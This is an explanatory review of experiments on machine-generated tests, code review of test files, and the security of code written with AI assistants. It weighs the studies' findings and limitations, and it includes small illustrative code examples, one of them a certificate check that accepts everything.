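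Human review may also become less useful as models improve. If 95 of 100 assertions were correct and reviewers judged them as people did in the survey, they would catch two or three of the five wrong ones but reject about 25 correct ones.

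## Finding bugs with machine-generated tests

Test generators are older than language models, and researchers had already studied whether they help people find bugs. EvoSuite, a research tool, writes unit tests for a Java class (code that bundles data with the functions that use it). It searches for inputs that together run as much of the class as possible. It has no specification of what the class should do, so it records the class's actual outputs as the expected ones. All its tests therefore pass at first, even if the class has bugs.

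Researchers usually judge such tools by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Branch coverage is stricter and counts how many of the possible outcomes of the program's conditions the tests reach. An invented example shows how it can reach 100% without exposing a bug. Suppose that parcels of 20 kg or more should cost 15 euros to send and lighter ones 5:

```python
def postage(weight):
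    if weight > 20:
        return 15
    return 5
```

The comparison should be "at least 20", not "more than 20". A generator might write these tests:

```python
assert postage(20) == 5
assert postage(31) == 15
```

Both tests pass, and together they reach both outcomes of the condition. Someone who knows the price list can see that a 20 kg parcel should cost 15 euros. If they correct the assertion, the test fails and exposes the bug. If the generator had picked 7 instead of 20, coverage would still be 100%, but reading the tests would not reveal the bug. To find the bug this way, the generator has to pick an input that triggers it, and a person has to notice that the recorded output is wrong. High coverage makes such an input more likely, but it doesn't help the person notice the wrong output.

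### More coverage, but no clear gain in bugs

*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 97 people in total. In the first, originally published in 2013, 49 people, mostly students, each spent an hour testing a Java class that contained five planted bugs. Some wrote all their tests by hand, while others started with tests generated by EvoSuite and could correct, delete or add to them. In the second, 48 students each tested two classes, one by hand and one with EvoSuite. The researchers counted a bug as found if at least one of a participant's final tests passed on the correct class and failed on a version with that bug.

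| Class | Branch coverage, EvoSuite / by hand | Bugs found out of 5, EvoSuite / by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Option, first experiment | 85% / 21% | 0.38 / 0.89 |
| Rational, first experiment | 87% / 83% | 2.29 / 2.60 |
| DocType, first experiment (faulty set-up) | 15% / 24% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Option, second experiment | 82% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.58 |
| Rational, second experiment | 83% / 82% | 1.92 / 1.17 |
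| DocType, second experiment | 81% / 27% | 0.83 / 1.00 |
| ArrayIntList, second experiment | 79% / 50% | 0.75 / 0.08 |

On Option, which represents a command-line option, EvoSuite users had about four times the coverage of people writing tests by hand but found slightly fewer bugs. None of the differences in bugs found reliably favored either method. Each figure comes from only 5 to 12 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Averaged over the four classes in the second experiment, people found 0.96 bugs with EvoSuite and 0.71 by hand.

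The largest gap was on ArrayIntList, a list of whole numbers. Twelve people testing by hand found one bug in total, while twelve EvoSuite users found nine. The planted bugs broke the class so badly that adding an element caused an error. Fraser and colleagues suspect that people testing by hand couldn't find a way to use the class, whereas EvoSuite tries inputs whether or not the class behaves like a list.

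Tests that only record what a program does cannot filter out incorrect programs, so people will wrongly accept fewer programs only if the tests help them detect more errors.

### Why wrong outputs stayed in the tests

EvoSuite often generated inputs that could reveal bugs. In the first experiment, Fraser and colleagues calculated how many bugs the original generated tests would have exposed if people had corrected every wrong assertion. The averages were 3.0 for Option, 2.9 for Rational and 2.6 for DocType. People exposed at most about 13% of these bugs in Option, 80% in Rational and 38% in DocType. The true rates were probably lower, since people found some bugs with tests they had added themselves.

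Rational, which represents a fraction, was a small class, and people could work out many of its results in their heads. DocType represents the declaration at the top of an XML document, and this is one of the tests that EvoSuite generated for it, slightly shortened:

```java
DocType d = new DocType("MGRFCXLD", "MGRFCXLD", "MGRFCXLD");
d.setRootElementName("MGRFCXLD");
assertEquals("[nu.xom.DocType: MGRFCXLD]", d.toString());
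```

The test is meant to check the method that renames the document's main element. A person would probably set a recognisable name and read it back. This test instead sets the name the element already has, so it would pass even if the method did nothing. To judge the expected output, the reader also has to know how the class is converted to text.

Of the 72 people who answered, 54 agreed at least partly that confirming a suggested assertion was easier than adding one themselves. But in the first experiment, the average number of wrong tests stayed fairly constant over the hour, and rose slightly among EvoSuite users. The final EvoSuite-based tests for Option included an average of 8.5 that would fail on a correct class, compared with 1.2 in the handwritten ones. The pattern was less consistent in the second experiment, where people testing Rational by hand left more wrong tests than EvoSuite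 users did.

Participants were also reluctant to delete bad tests. In the first experiment, a configuration mistake prevented EvoSuite from loading a file that DocType needed. As a result, many of its tests expected an error that did not occur when participants ran them. No one noticed the cause. Participants deleted some of these tests but spent much of the hour trying to repair the rest.

On Rational, EvoSuite users spent the first 20 to 30 minutes mostly understanding the generated tests. Those who added more tests of their own found more bugs (correlation 0.72), while those who kept more generated tests unchanged found fewer (−0.50). These correlations come from fewer than ten people, and the better testers may simply have had more time left to write tests.

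The generated tests do not seem to have made people overconfident. After using EvoSuite, 26% agreed at least partly that they were certain they had found all the bugs, compared with 31% after testing by hand. They were also less likely to think they had produced a good set of tests (46% compared with 56%). But they had been told to look for faults, and passing tests may be more reassuring to someone who hopes the code is finished.

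### Once a test has failed

People seem to make good use of generated tests once they know the tests have exposed a bug. In *Do Automatically Generated Test Cases Make Debugging Easier?*, Ceccato, Marchetto and colleagues (2015) gave participants two Java programs, each with four bugs and one failing test per bug. One program's tests were handwritten, and the other's were generated. Participants had two hours per program to fix the bugs.

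Twenty-nine students fixed an average of 1.65 bugs with tests from Randoop, a tool that builds tests from random method calls, and 0.89 with handwritten tests (p = 0.04). In a separate experiment, 15 researchers fixed an average of 2.73 bugs whether they used tests from EvoSuite, another test generator, or handwritten ones. Ceccato and colleagues think Randoop's tests may have helped because they were easier to follow as they ran. Randoop's tests ran an average of 117 lines of the program, compared with 676 for the handwritten tests, so the students had less code to search for the cause of a bug.

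The researchers chose or adjusted the bugs so that generated tests would reveal them, which may have favoured those tests. Still, the results suggest that meaningless names and random values are less of a problem when tracing a known failure than when deciding whether a passing test is right.

Explanations can help people who start from passing tests. In *The Impact of Test Case Summaries on Bug Fixing Performance* (2016), Panichella, Panichella and colleagues gave 30 people, including seven professional developers, the faulty Rational and ArrayIntList classes from the experiments by Fraser and colleagues. Each person had 45 minutes per class and started from EvoSuite's tests. For one of the two classes, the tests came with comments from the tool TestDescriber, which described the class, what each line of a test did and which conditions in the program it reached.

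People fixed a median of four of the five bugs in Rational with the comments and two without them. On ArrayIntList, the medians were three and two. Both differences were statistically significant. Branch coverage was almost the same with and without the comments (86% in both cases on Rational, 68% and 67% on ArrayIntList), so people fixed more bugs without running more of the code.

This result differs from that of the survey on assertions, in which comments brought no overall improvement, possibly because the survey's comments only paraphrased the assertion. TestDescriber also explained the class and showed which path a particular input took through it. The instructions may also have mattered, since Panichella and colleagues told all participants that the generated tests passed because they recorded the code's current behaviour, and that wrong assertions needed correcting. The experiment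 shows that comments improved EvoSuite's tests, but it had no group without generated tests, so it doesn't show whether the improved tests were better than testing by hand.

### Saving time while writing code

In the experiments described so far, people tested or repaired code they had not written. In *Automated Unit Test Generation during Software Development*, Rojas, Fraser and Arcuri (2015) asked 41 students to write two Java classes from specifications and test them as they went. The students had an hour for each class and could use EvoSuite for only one of them.

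With EvoSuite, students spent 36% less time on tests, an average of about 12 minutes instead of 19. The researchers then ran separate reference tests on the students' code and found no clear difference in quality. For example, implementations of one class had an average of 6.1 failures and errors with EvoSuite and 6.3 without it. Students reported being less certain that their code was correct when they had used EvoSuite.

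Rojas and colleagues worried that developers might take the generated tests for granted. On three of the four Java classes, students who ran EvoSuite more often tended to write worse code. Students who spent longer on the generated tests tended to write better code, also on three of the four. With about ten students working on each class, all of these correlations could be due to chance. Students may also have run EvoSuite more often because their code was already going badly.

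### Language models as test writers

Language models can write tests from a description of what the code should do, so these tests can fail on faulty code the first time someone runs them. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of students who had an hour to look for bugs in a Java library of lists and other collections. The first group, 48 students, tested the library by hand for a study published in 2012. The newer group, 30 master's students, used language models; most used ChatGPT, in versions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and some used GitHub Copilot.

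| Average per person | With language models | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% |
| Bugs found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The students with language models found significantly more bugs (p = 0.013), but only about a sixth of the 38 known ones. One of them found no bugs, compared with seven in the earlier group. A test counted as a false alarm if it failed on the version of the library without the planted bugs. The researchers inspected 158 such failures by hand, and three revealed a real bug that nobody had known about.

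Much of the increase in false alarms seems to come from the larger number of tests, since false alarms made up 8.6% of the tests written with language models and 10.0% of those written by hand. But anyone investigating the failures still has almost twice as many false alarms to check when the tests are written with language models. Among the ten people in each group who found the most bugs, false alarms rose from 23 by hand to 78 with language models.

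Students received the library's documentation and compiled files but not its source code, so their models probably took most expected outputs from the documentation or from general knowledge of Java collections instead of copying what the code did. This may be why more tests detected more bugs here but not with EvoSuite. The library closely resembles the standard Java one, which the models must have known well, so the advantage could be smaller on unfamiliar code.

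The experiment measured the students' tests more directly than their judgement. The researchers counted a bug as found if any submitted test failed on a version containing it, even if the student didn't understand why. The students' false alarms suggest they often didn't know which failures came from real bugs, or had no time to check.

### A control group from 2012

Ramler and colleagues did not randomly assign people to use a language model or work by hand, and the two groups took part more than a decade apart. Students' training and programming tools may have changed in that time, and most of the newer group worked part-time in software or related fields. Any of these differences could have increased the number of bugs found.

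Three of the 34 participants in the newer experiment withheld their results, perhaps because they had done badly, which could have biased the average upward. But even if all three had used language models and found nothing, the average would drop only from 6.5 to 5.9, still well above 3.7. Experience may not explain much either, since a 2013 replication with professional developers testing by hand found no significant difference from the students.

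In other experiments, results varied considerably even when the material stayed the same. People who tested Rational by hand found an average of 2.6 bugs in the first experiment by Fraser and colleagues and 1.2 in the second, at the same university. EvoSuite users in the second experiment found a median of zero bugs in ArrayIntList, while participants without comments in the study by Panichella and colleagues fixed a median of two. Those groups were much smaller than the ones Ramler and colleagues compared, so chance affected their results more. They also had different instructions in the two studies, so comparing across experiments can mix the effect of a tool with the effects of other differences. The language models probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

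### From human code to AI code

People wrote most of the code in these experiments, and the bugs were mainly small planted changes. AI-written code may instead do something other than what was requested, and tests that the same model writes from the finished code tend to contain the same mistake. A person then has to notice the mistake, as with EvoSuite's tests. Model-written tests usually have more sensible names and values than EvoSuite's, which should make mistakes easier to notice but can also make a wrong expected output look more plausible.

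Tests written from the description alone are closer to those in the experiment by Ramler and colleagues. But the models in that experiment had not written the library, so they had no particular reason to repeat its bugs. A model that tests its own program may misread the description when writing the program and again when writing the tests.

Participants in these studies also had a different role from a developer who requests a function. They spent up to an hour or two on code they had been asked to test or repair. The developer usually wants to use the function and move on, and will probably study its tests less closely, but at least knows what the function is for. Most participants had to learn that from documentation.

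## Reading tests during code review

A code reviewer has more freedom than the participants in the bug-finding experiments and may read a change's tests first, last or not at all. Many projects run the tests automatically and display the result next to the change, so a reviewer can see that the tests pass without knowing what they check.

### Tests first, code first or no tests

Some developers recommend reading the tests before the production code (the program itself), because tests show what a change is meant to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment on this approach with 93 people, most of whom had at least two years' professional experience.

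Participants reviewed one or two changes to a small open-source game written in Java. One change added a feature and its tests, and the other reorganised existing code and added a test. The researchers planted nearly all the defects. One change contained four bugs and two maintainability problems, and the other contained five bugs and three maintainability problems. The bugs included a copy-and-paste mistake and a wrong boundary check. Maintainability problems, such as a misleading name or incorrect documentation, make code harder to work with without making it fail.

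For each review, the software randomly chose whether the participant saw the tests first, the production code first, or only the production code. Participants who had both could switch between them freely.

| Average per review | Tests first | Production code first | Production code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in production code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in production code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
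| Bugs found in tests | 40% | 17% | not shown |
| Maintainability problems found in tests | 18% | 13% | not shown |
| Time spent | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Participants who read the tests first found more of the bugs in the tests and fewer of the maintainability problems in the production code (p < 0.01 for both). The other differences between the two reading orders could be due to chance. Two experienced reviewers, who did not know which order each participant had followed, rated the comments from both orders as equally useful.

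Reviewers may have found more test bugs simply because they read the tests while still fresh. One developer in an accompanying survey said that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get". Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found a similar effect when they moved a defective file from first place to last. The odds that a reviewer noticed the defect were 64% lower when the file came last for one of the two types of defect, but position did not affect the other type.

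The last column of the table is a more direct measure of whether tests help. Reviewers found 28% of the production bugs without tests and 28% or 33% with them, so having tests to read made no clear difference. But with only 50 to 60 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. That range is approximate because the paper gives the total number of reviews as 154 in one place and about 180 in another. The tests also contained planted bugs, which may have made them a poor guide to the code.

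The experiment was also unlikely to detect reviewers being less careful when a change came with tests. Participants knew they were looking for defects, and they read the tests instead of seeing a message that the tests had passed. The researchers also discarded any review that took five minutes or less and contained no comments. This sensibly removed people who weren't trying, but it would also have removed anyone who was reassured by the tests and quickly approved the change without comment.

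Results also depended heavily on which code change was reviewed. After adjustment for reading order and experience, the odds of finding a test bug were about seven times as high in one change as in the other. Reading the tests first multiplied those odds by about 3.5. The study used only two changes, so it is hard to say how well either figure applies to other code.

### Why reviewers start with the production code

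Spadini and colleagues also surveyed 103 developers who review tests. Only 18% always or almost always started with the tests, 40% never or almost never did, and the rest did occasionally.

Fifteen respondents considered the production code more important or wanted to see the "real change" first. Another 13 argued that nobody can judge a test before knowing what the code is supposed to do. One wanted to "form my own opinion of what should be tested" before looking at the tests, which seems a good way to notice what they leave out. But a reviewer who learns what a program should do from its code may accept the code's mistakes as correct, and one who starts with the tests may do the same with a wrong expected output. If there is a specification, reading it first avoids both problems.

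Other reasons were more practical. Fifteen respondents said that review tools list files alphabetically, which usually puts the production code first, and many reviewers follow the list. Six of the nine experiment participants who were interviewed said that starting with the tests works only if the tests are well written, which they often aren't.

Eighteen respondents liked tests as a short overview of what the code does. Six said their choice depended on how well they knew the code, and one of them said they started with the tests when the code was unfamiliar. Developers reviewing AI-written code may often be unfamiliar with it.

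### How often reviewers comment on tests

In an earlier study, *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) measured how much reviewers discuss tests in everyday work, using more than 300,000 reviews from three open-source projects, Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. When a change contained both production and test files, 43% of the production files received a comment, compared with 29% of the test files. When a change contained only one kind, the figures were 44% for production files and 48% for test files. So reviewers do discuss tests, but less when the change also contains production code.

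Test files do not seem to need less checking than other files. The researchers used nine characteristics of a file to predict whether it would turn out to have a defect, and the least informative was whether it was a test file.

Reviewers rarely commented on wrong assertions. In a sample of 600 comments on test files, 35% suggested improvements, 32% asked for explanations or expressed doubts, and only 9% pointed out defects. About one in seven of the defect comments, or roughly eight in total, concerned an assertion that checked the wrong thing. The sample doesn't show how many wrong assertions the tests contained.

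Five of the 12 developers interviewed for the study said they sometimes don't look at the tests at all, because knowing that tests exist is enough. One said that when you see a test file, "you trust the developer who wrote it", and added that this trust may go too far. Interviews can't show whether this trust lets more bugs through.

### After projects adopted GitHub Actions

GitHub Actions, introduced in 2019, lets a project run tasks automatically, often including its tests, whenever someone opens a pull request, GitHub's name for a change proposed for review. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (March 2026), Sun, Wu and colleagues repeated the 2018 analysis on six large projects (Pandas, Moby, Spark, Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow) and examined what happened after each adopted the service.

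The researchers kept 68,892 pull requests that had at least one reviewer comment. In pull requests that changed both production and test files, 36% of the production files and 27% of the test files received a comment. The odds of a comment were 1.54 times as high for production files as for test files, compared with 1.90 times in the 2018 study.

For the comparison over time, Sun and colleagues divided the year before adoption and the year after it into 30-day periods, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the adoption date. For each period they calculated the same odds ratio (OR) and fitted this model:

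ln(OR) = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since adoption + controls

β₁ is the trend before adoption, β₂ is any sudden jump at adoption, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The variable "after" is 0 before adoption and 1 after it. The controls account for differences between projects and for the share of test files in the changes. A positive β₂ means comments shifted towards production code at adoption.

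Across all six projects, β₂ was 0.283, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.537). Sun and colleagues then removed VSCode, where only 236 of 24,796 review comments concerned test files. Without it, β₂ was 0.329 (p = 0.007), which corresponds to a 39% increase in the odds ratio. The trend showed no clear change.

Removing an awkward project after seeing the data is risky because it can produce a false result. Here, leaving out VSCode barely changed the estimate and mainly made it more precise. This makes the decision easier to defend, but the finding would be more convincing if the researchers had set a rule for exclusions in advance.

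A higher odds ratio could also mean that reviewers commented more on production code rather than less on tests, so Sun and colleagues looked at each project's test files separately. In Pandas and Spark, the typical share of changed test files that received a comment and the number of comments per test file both dropped at adoption (p < 0.001). The decline continued in Spark. In Flink, VSCode and TensorFlow, the monthly medians were at or near zero both before and after adoption, so they could hardly have fallen.

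The clearest evidence of a decline comes from two projects. They adopted GitHub Actions within about three months of each other in 2019, so another change on GitHub around that time could have affected both.

The researchers also sorted 770 comments on test files by topic, 385 from before adoption and 385 from after. Comments about defects fell from about 28 to 14, and suggestions for improving the tests fell from about 217 to 205. The overall mix of topics did not change significantly (p = 0.184). Tested alone, the drop in defect comments would have a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence because any of the six topics could have been singled out. Because the two samples were the same size, they can't show whether the number of comments changed.

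Reviewers' starting point stayed about the same. Their first comment was on a test file in 25.4% of pull requests before adoption and 26.0% after. They were more likely to start with the production code when more of it had changed.

### What fewer comments can mean

Sun and colleagues suspect that reviewers came to trust the automation and read the tests less. That would explain the results for Pandas and Spark, but they compared periods before and after adoption, not pull requests with passing and failing tests. Reviewers may also have seen test results before adoption, because thousands of projects moved to GitHub Actions from Travis CI, an older service that also runs tests automatically.

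The adoption date is also an imperfect guide, because it marks when a project first set up GitHub Actions for any purpose. In *GitHub Actions*, Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues (2022) describe an astronomy project that used the tool to welcome new contributors.

Comments are also an uncertain measure of scrutiny. A reviewer who reads a test carefully and finds nothing wrong may leave no comment, and automatic checks may have reported the small faults that people used to point out. *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of how the order of files affects reviews, treats the number of comments as an incomplete measure of attention for similar reasons. Comment counts can also overstate scrutiny. Sun and colleagues excluded pull requests that no reviewer had commented on, so if more changes went through without discussion, their data would not show it.

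Evidence from larger collections of projects is mixed. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 projects that adopted Travis CI and found about one fewer review comment per change after adoption. Developers kept updating their pull requests about as often as before. Updates might have fallen if reviewers had simply stopped noticing problems, although failing tests could have prompted some of them instead. Wessel and colleagues modelled 662 projects that adopted GitHub Actions and found more comments on accepted pull requests, fewer on rejected ones, and fewer acceptances overall, which is hard to reconcile with reviewers becoming less careful in general.

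Rahman and Roy report that passing builds attract further review, but their counts don't show that passing builds attract more review than failing ones. Of the pull requests whose review comments changed after a build, 64% had just had a passing build, which is no higher than the 69% of all the builds that passed.

Developers say that automatic results affect them. In *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023), they often mentioned confidence when explaining how automated builds influence their reviews. The paper also cites an earlier finding that pull requests with successful builds were about 1.5 times as likely to be accepted. Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 practitioners about bots that comment on pull requests. The practitioners attributed a drop in discussion partly to the confidence these comments give. Some of this confidence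 is justified, because changes that pass their tests are more likely to be correct.

### Experiments that vary what reviewers see

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether reviewers saw that the code's tests had passed, for either human-written or AI-written code. The closest experiments with human-written code varied other information on the page.

Ford, Behroozi and colleagues, in *Beyond the Code Itself*, tracked the eyes of 42 programmers as they reviewed mock pull requests for a game of noughts and crosses. They varied the name and picture of the code's author and whether the code had a bug. In the 20 recordings they analysed in detail, participants spent an average of 57% of their viewing time on the code and 32% on signs of technical experience, such as the author's past contributions. Reviewers evidently look for clues outside the code. A test result could be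 one, but the researchers did not include test results among the page elements they analysed.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, one of them taken from the 2019 experiment on reading order. The researchers randomly varied labels showing whether the code's author was a junior or senior developer and whether they had used AI. The seniority label affected participants' ratings of the code, but the AI label did not. Replacing one of these labels with a test result would come close to the missing experiment, especially since three of the four pieces of code contain known bugs.

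## Security experiments with AI assistants

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether passing tests make people overconfident, but several researchers have studied whether AI assistants do. Their experiments concern security, since a program can do everything its user wants and still let an attacker in. In the best-known experiment, people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to think it was secure. This suggests that passing tests may also make people feel safe without making their code safer.

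*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little effect on security, and *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) found a possible benefit on the harder of two problems. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant helped professionals write working code but did not make the code significantly more secure.

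| Experiment | Participants | Model | Tasks | Security measure | Confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex (davinci-002) | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Two raters graded each answer | Agreement that the answer was correct, and that it was secure |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58, nearly all students | Codex (cushman-001) | A shopping-list program in C | Known weaknesses per line and per function | None reported |
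| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly graduate students | GitHub Copilot, based on Codex | Two problems in C | Share of listed weaknesses avoided | Ratings of correctness and security |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o | Two Java tasks using security libraries | Mistakes from a fixed list | Agreement that the answer was secure |

Codex was OpenAI's family of code-writing models in 2022. In the two older experiments, each person worked either with or without an assistant. In the other two, everyone did one task with Copilot and one without. All participants knew the researchers were interested in security, so they may have paid more attention to it than they would at work.

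### Effects on security

Perry and colleagues gave 33 people an AI assistant and had 14 work without one. The table shows the share of answers that the raters judged fully secure.

| Task | With the assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one directory only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
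| Write a number with commas, in C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant more often used ciphers that are trivial to break. On the database task, many put the user's input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands.

The evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests, mainly because so few people worked without the assistant. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience, student status and security training and corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the five differences was statistically significant. Across all tasks, the assistant roughly halved the odds of an acceptably secure answer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase (p = 0.056). The paper also gives two figures for the share of people without the assistant who left the database open to attack, 7% in the text and 21% in a table. The difference from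 the assisted group's 36% would be statistically significant only if the 7% figure is correct.

Sandoval and colleagues gave students, some with an AI assistant and some without, two weeks to write 11 functions in C, a language in which a small mistake in handling memory can let an attacker take over a program. Students with the assistant finished more functions and passed more tests, though these differences could be due to chance. Three of the researchers then searched the code by hand for known types of weakness. They tested whether the assisted group was at most 10% worse than the other group, a margin they took from medical trials. They could conclude this about severe weaknesses per line for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

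Asare and colleagues scored each solution from 0 to 100. On the easier problem, signing users in, the median was 82 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36), so a benefit on harder problems is only a possibility for further research to test.

In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, participants wrote one program that opens a secure connection to a server and another that gets a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. Everyone's connection worked. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot wrote working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it (p = 0.007). But none of the programs the researchers checked for security was fully secure. Copilot users made a few of the security mistakes slightly less often, but the difference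 could be due to chance.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that also found no clear effect. In it, 159 developers built a small web application with user accounts. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. Security did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

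### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. In the *Lost at C* experiment, students with the assistant had up to 22% fewer severe weaknesses per line on average. But they also wrote more lines, which lowers the per-line rate for the same number of weaknesses. Their rate of severe weaknesses per compiled function was slightly higher than the other students' (2.21 against 2.09).

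The results also depend on which programs the researchers included. Perry and colleagues graded every answer, and an answer that didn't work could still count as secure. Asare and colleagues analysed only solutions that passed a basic test, and Mousavi and colleagues analysed only those that worked or nearly worked. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) recommends running functional tests before any security analysis, so that broken code doesn't distort the comparison.

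This filter can itself distort the comparison if the assistant helps people get their code working. Copilot doubled the number of working programs on the Gmail task. Some of the extra programs probably came from weaker programmers whose code would have been excluded if they had worked alone. Including their code could make Copilot look worse for security than it is.

An assistant can lower the share of people who write secure code only if some would write it without help. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, nobody wrote a fully secure program without Copilot, so Copilot could not lower that share. There was more room for a drop in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, where up to half of the participants without the assistant gave secure answers.

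The tasks also differed. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on a single choice, such as which encryption library to use, so anyone who accepted the assistant's choice also got its flaws. People without the assistant sometimes learned about a danger while searching the web for a way to do the task. In the C program, most weaknesses came from checks that both groups tended to forget. Students with the assistant had written about 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of their weaknesses, so the model's suggestions were about as risky as their own work.

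The samples are small enough that chance could explain much of the remaining disagreement. The wide interval around Perry and colleagues' estimate includes both a large harm and almost none, so the later results don't contradict it. The models are also old (Codex dates from 2021 and GPT-4o from 2024), and current assistants probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Confidence in insecure code

Perry and colleagues asked participants after each task whether they thought they had solved it securely. On all five tasks, people with the assistant agreed more strongly on average. The paper gives no significance test for this, and some of the averages come from very few people. For example, among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the 2.0 comes from only two people.

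Mousavi and colleagues asked almost the same question, and Copilot made no overall difference to the answers. Their published percentages work out to 31 of 44 people who believed their solution was secure when they had used Copilot, and 31 of 44 when they had not. On the Gmail task, 17 of 22 believed this with Copilot and 14 of 22 without it, while on the connection task the numbers were reversed. Copilot also helped people get the Gmail program working, so some may have taken working code as a sign of secure code, but a difference of three people is too small to show this.

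Participants overestimated the security of their code with or without an assistant. On the connection task, every program worked but none was secure, and about 70% of participants believed theirs was.

Participants in the study by Asare and colleagues were more doubtful about the security of their solutions than about their correctness. They rated correctness 4 or 5 out of 5 in 82% of cases, and security in 58%. On the harder problem, people without Copilot were less confident that their solutions were secure than people with it. Their solutions also scored lower on security, so some of the Copilot users' extra confidence may have been justified.

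### A program that trusts every certificate

One mistake found in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues shows why a working program can be misleading. When a program opens a secure connection, the server sends a certificate, a signed document used to prove its identity. The program should check that a trusted organisation issued the certificate. If the program skips this check, an attacker who can intercept the traffic can send their own certificate, pose as the server and read everything.

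Java's standard library checks certificates by default, and the researchers had set up every participant's machine to recognise their server. Even so, three of the 44 participants replaced the standard check with their own, two of them without Copilot and one with it. In simplified form, the replacement looks like this:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) {
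}
```

This method should raise an error if there is something wrong with the certificate. An empty method never raises one, so the program accepts every certificate. Now suppose the program comes with an ordinary functional test, written here with an invented `connect` function:

```java
assertTrue(connect("server.example").isConnected());
```

The test passes because the program connects. It would also pass with a proper check, so a developer can't use it to tell the two versions apart. Measuring coverage doesn't help either, because the empty method contains no code that the test could miss.

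Passing the test shows the developer that the program connects, which is useful, but it is no evidence that the program is secure, because secure and insecure programs are equally likely to pass.

### The tests that participants had

Sandoval and colleagues gave all participants basic functional tests that they could run with a single command. (The paper gives both 11 and 12 as the number of tests.) The researchers withheld another 43 tests for judging the finished code. Because people with and without the assistant had the same basic tests, the experiment can't show what difference the tests made. The paper also doesn't report how often participants ran them or how passing them affected participants' confidence.

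It does show that passing had little to do with security, as the average number of severe weaknesses per function makes clear:

| | All functions that compiled | Those that also passed the basic tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 2.21 | 2.24 |
| Without | 2.09 | 2.14 |

The figures for individual functions don't quite add up to these published totals, but they don't suggest that passing code was safer. For most of the 11 functions, versions that passed had at least as many severe weaknesses as compiled versions in general. One reason may be that unfinished code has fewer places where weaknesses can occur.

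For example, one student accepted a suggestion that writes the details of a shopping-list item into a fixed amount of memory without checking their length. The function passed the basic tests, but a very long item name would overflow into neighbouring memory. It failed one of the tests the researchers had withheld, but only because that test supplied no memory to write to, which exposed a separate weakness. Sandoval and colleagues point out that weaknesses in code that passes tests are more worrying, because people are more likely to use it.

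Asare and colleagues also supplied an optional basic test for each problem and withheld a more demanding one. The paper doesn't report how many people used the basic test. On the harder problem, solutions that passed the basic test still contained nearly half of the weaknesses the researchers looked for. The individual scores suggest that the more demanding test was also a poor guide to security. Solutions that passed both tests averaged 58 points, those that passed only the basic one averaged 49, and those that passed neither averaged 48. Each average covers ten people or fewer, so the best group's small advantage could be due to chance.

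Perry and colleagues do not mention giving participants tests, but some wrote their own. One received correct but insecure code for signing messages, wrote tests of its correctness, and submitted it when they passed. Another tested a function that formats numbers with commas but missed that it reserved too little memory for the text. A third put off testing, saying, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

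Mousavi and colleagues gave participants a partly written application for each task and describe no tests.

### From assistants to tests

These experiments can be used to argue that passing tests may make people more confident than they should be. The argument is that an AI assistant can make people more confident without making their code more secure, and that passing tests also reassure people.

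Only the premise about assistants has direct experimental support, and the results are mixed. Perry and colleagues found higher confidence together with less secure code. Mousavi and colleagues found no overall rise in confidence, and Asare and colleagues found that confidence rose along with somewhat better scores. The premise may still be true, since it is only about what can happen, but these results give little reason to think it usually does.

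The experiments more consistently show that people overrate the security of their code whether or not they have an assistant. This makes tests seem less dangerous in one respect, because people who are already sure their code is secure can't become much surer when they see it pass. It also means that people without tests won't necessarily be cautious.

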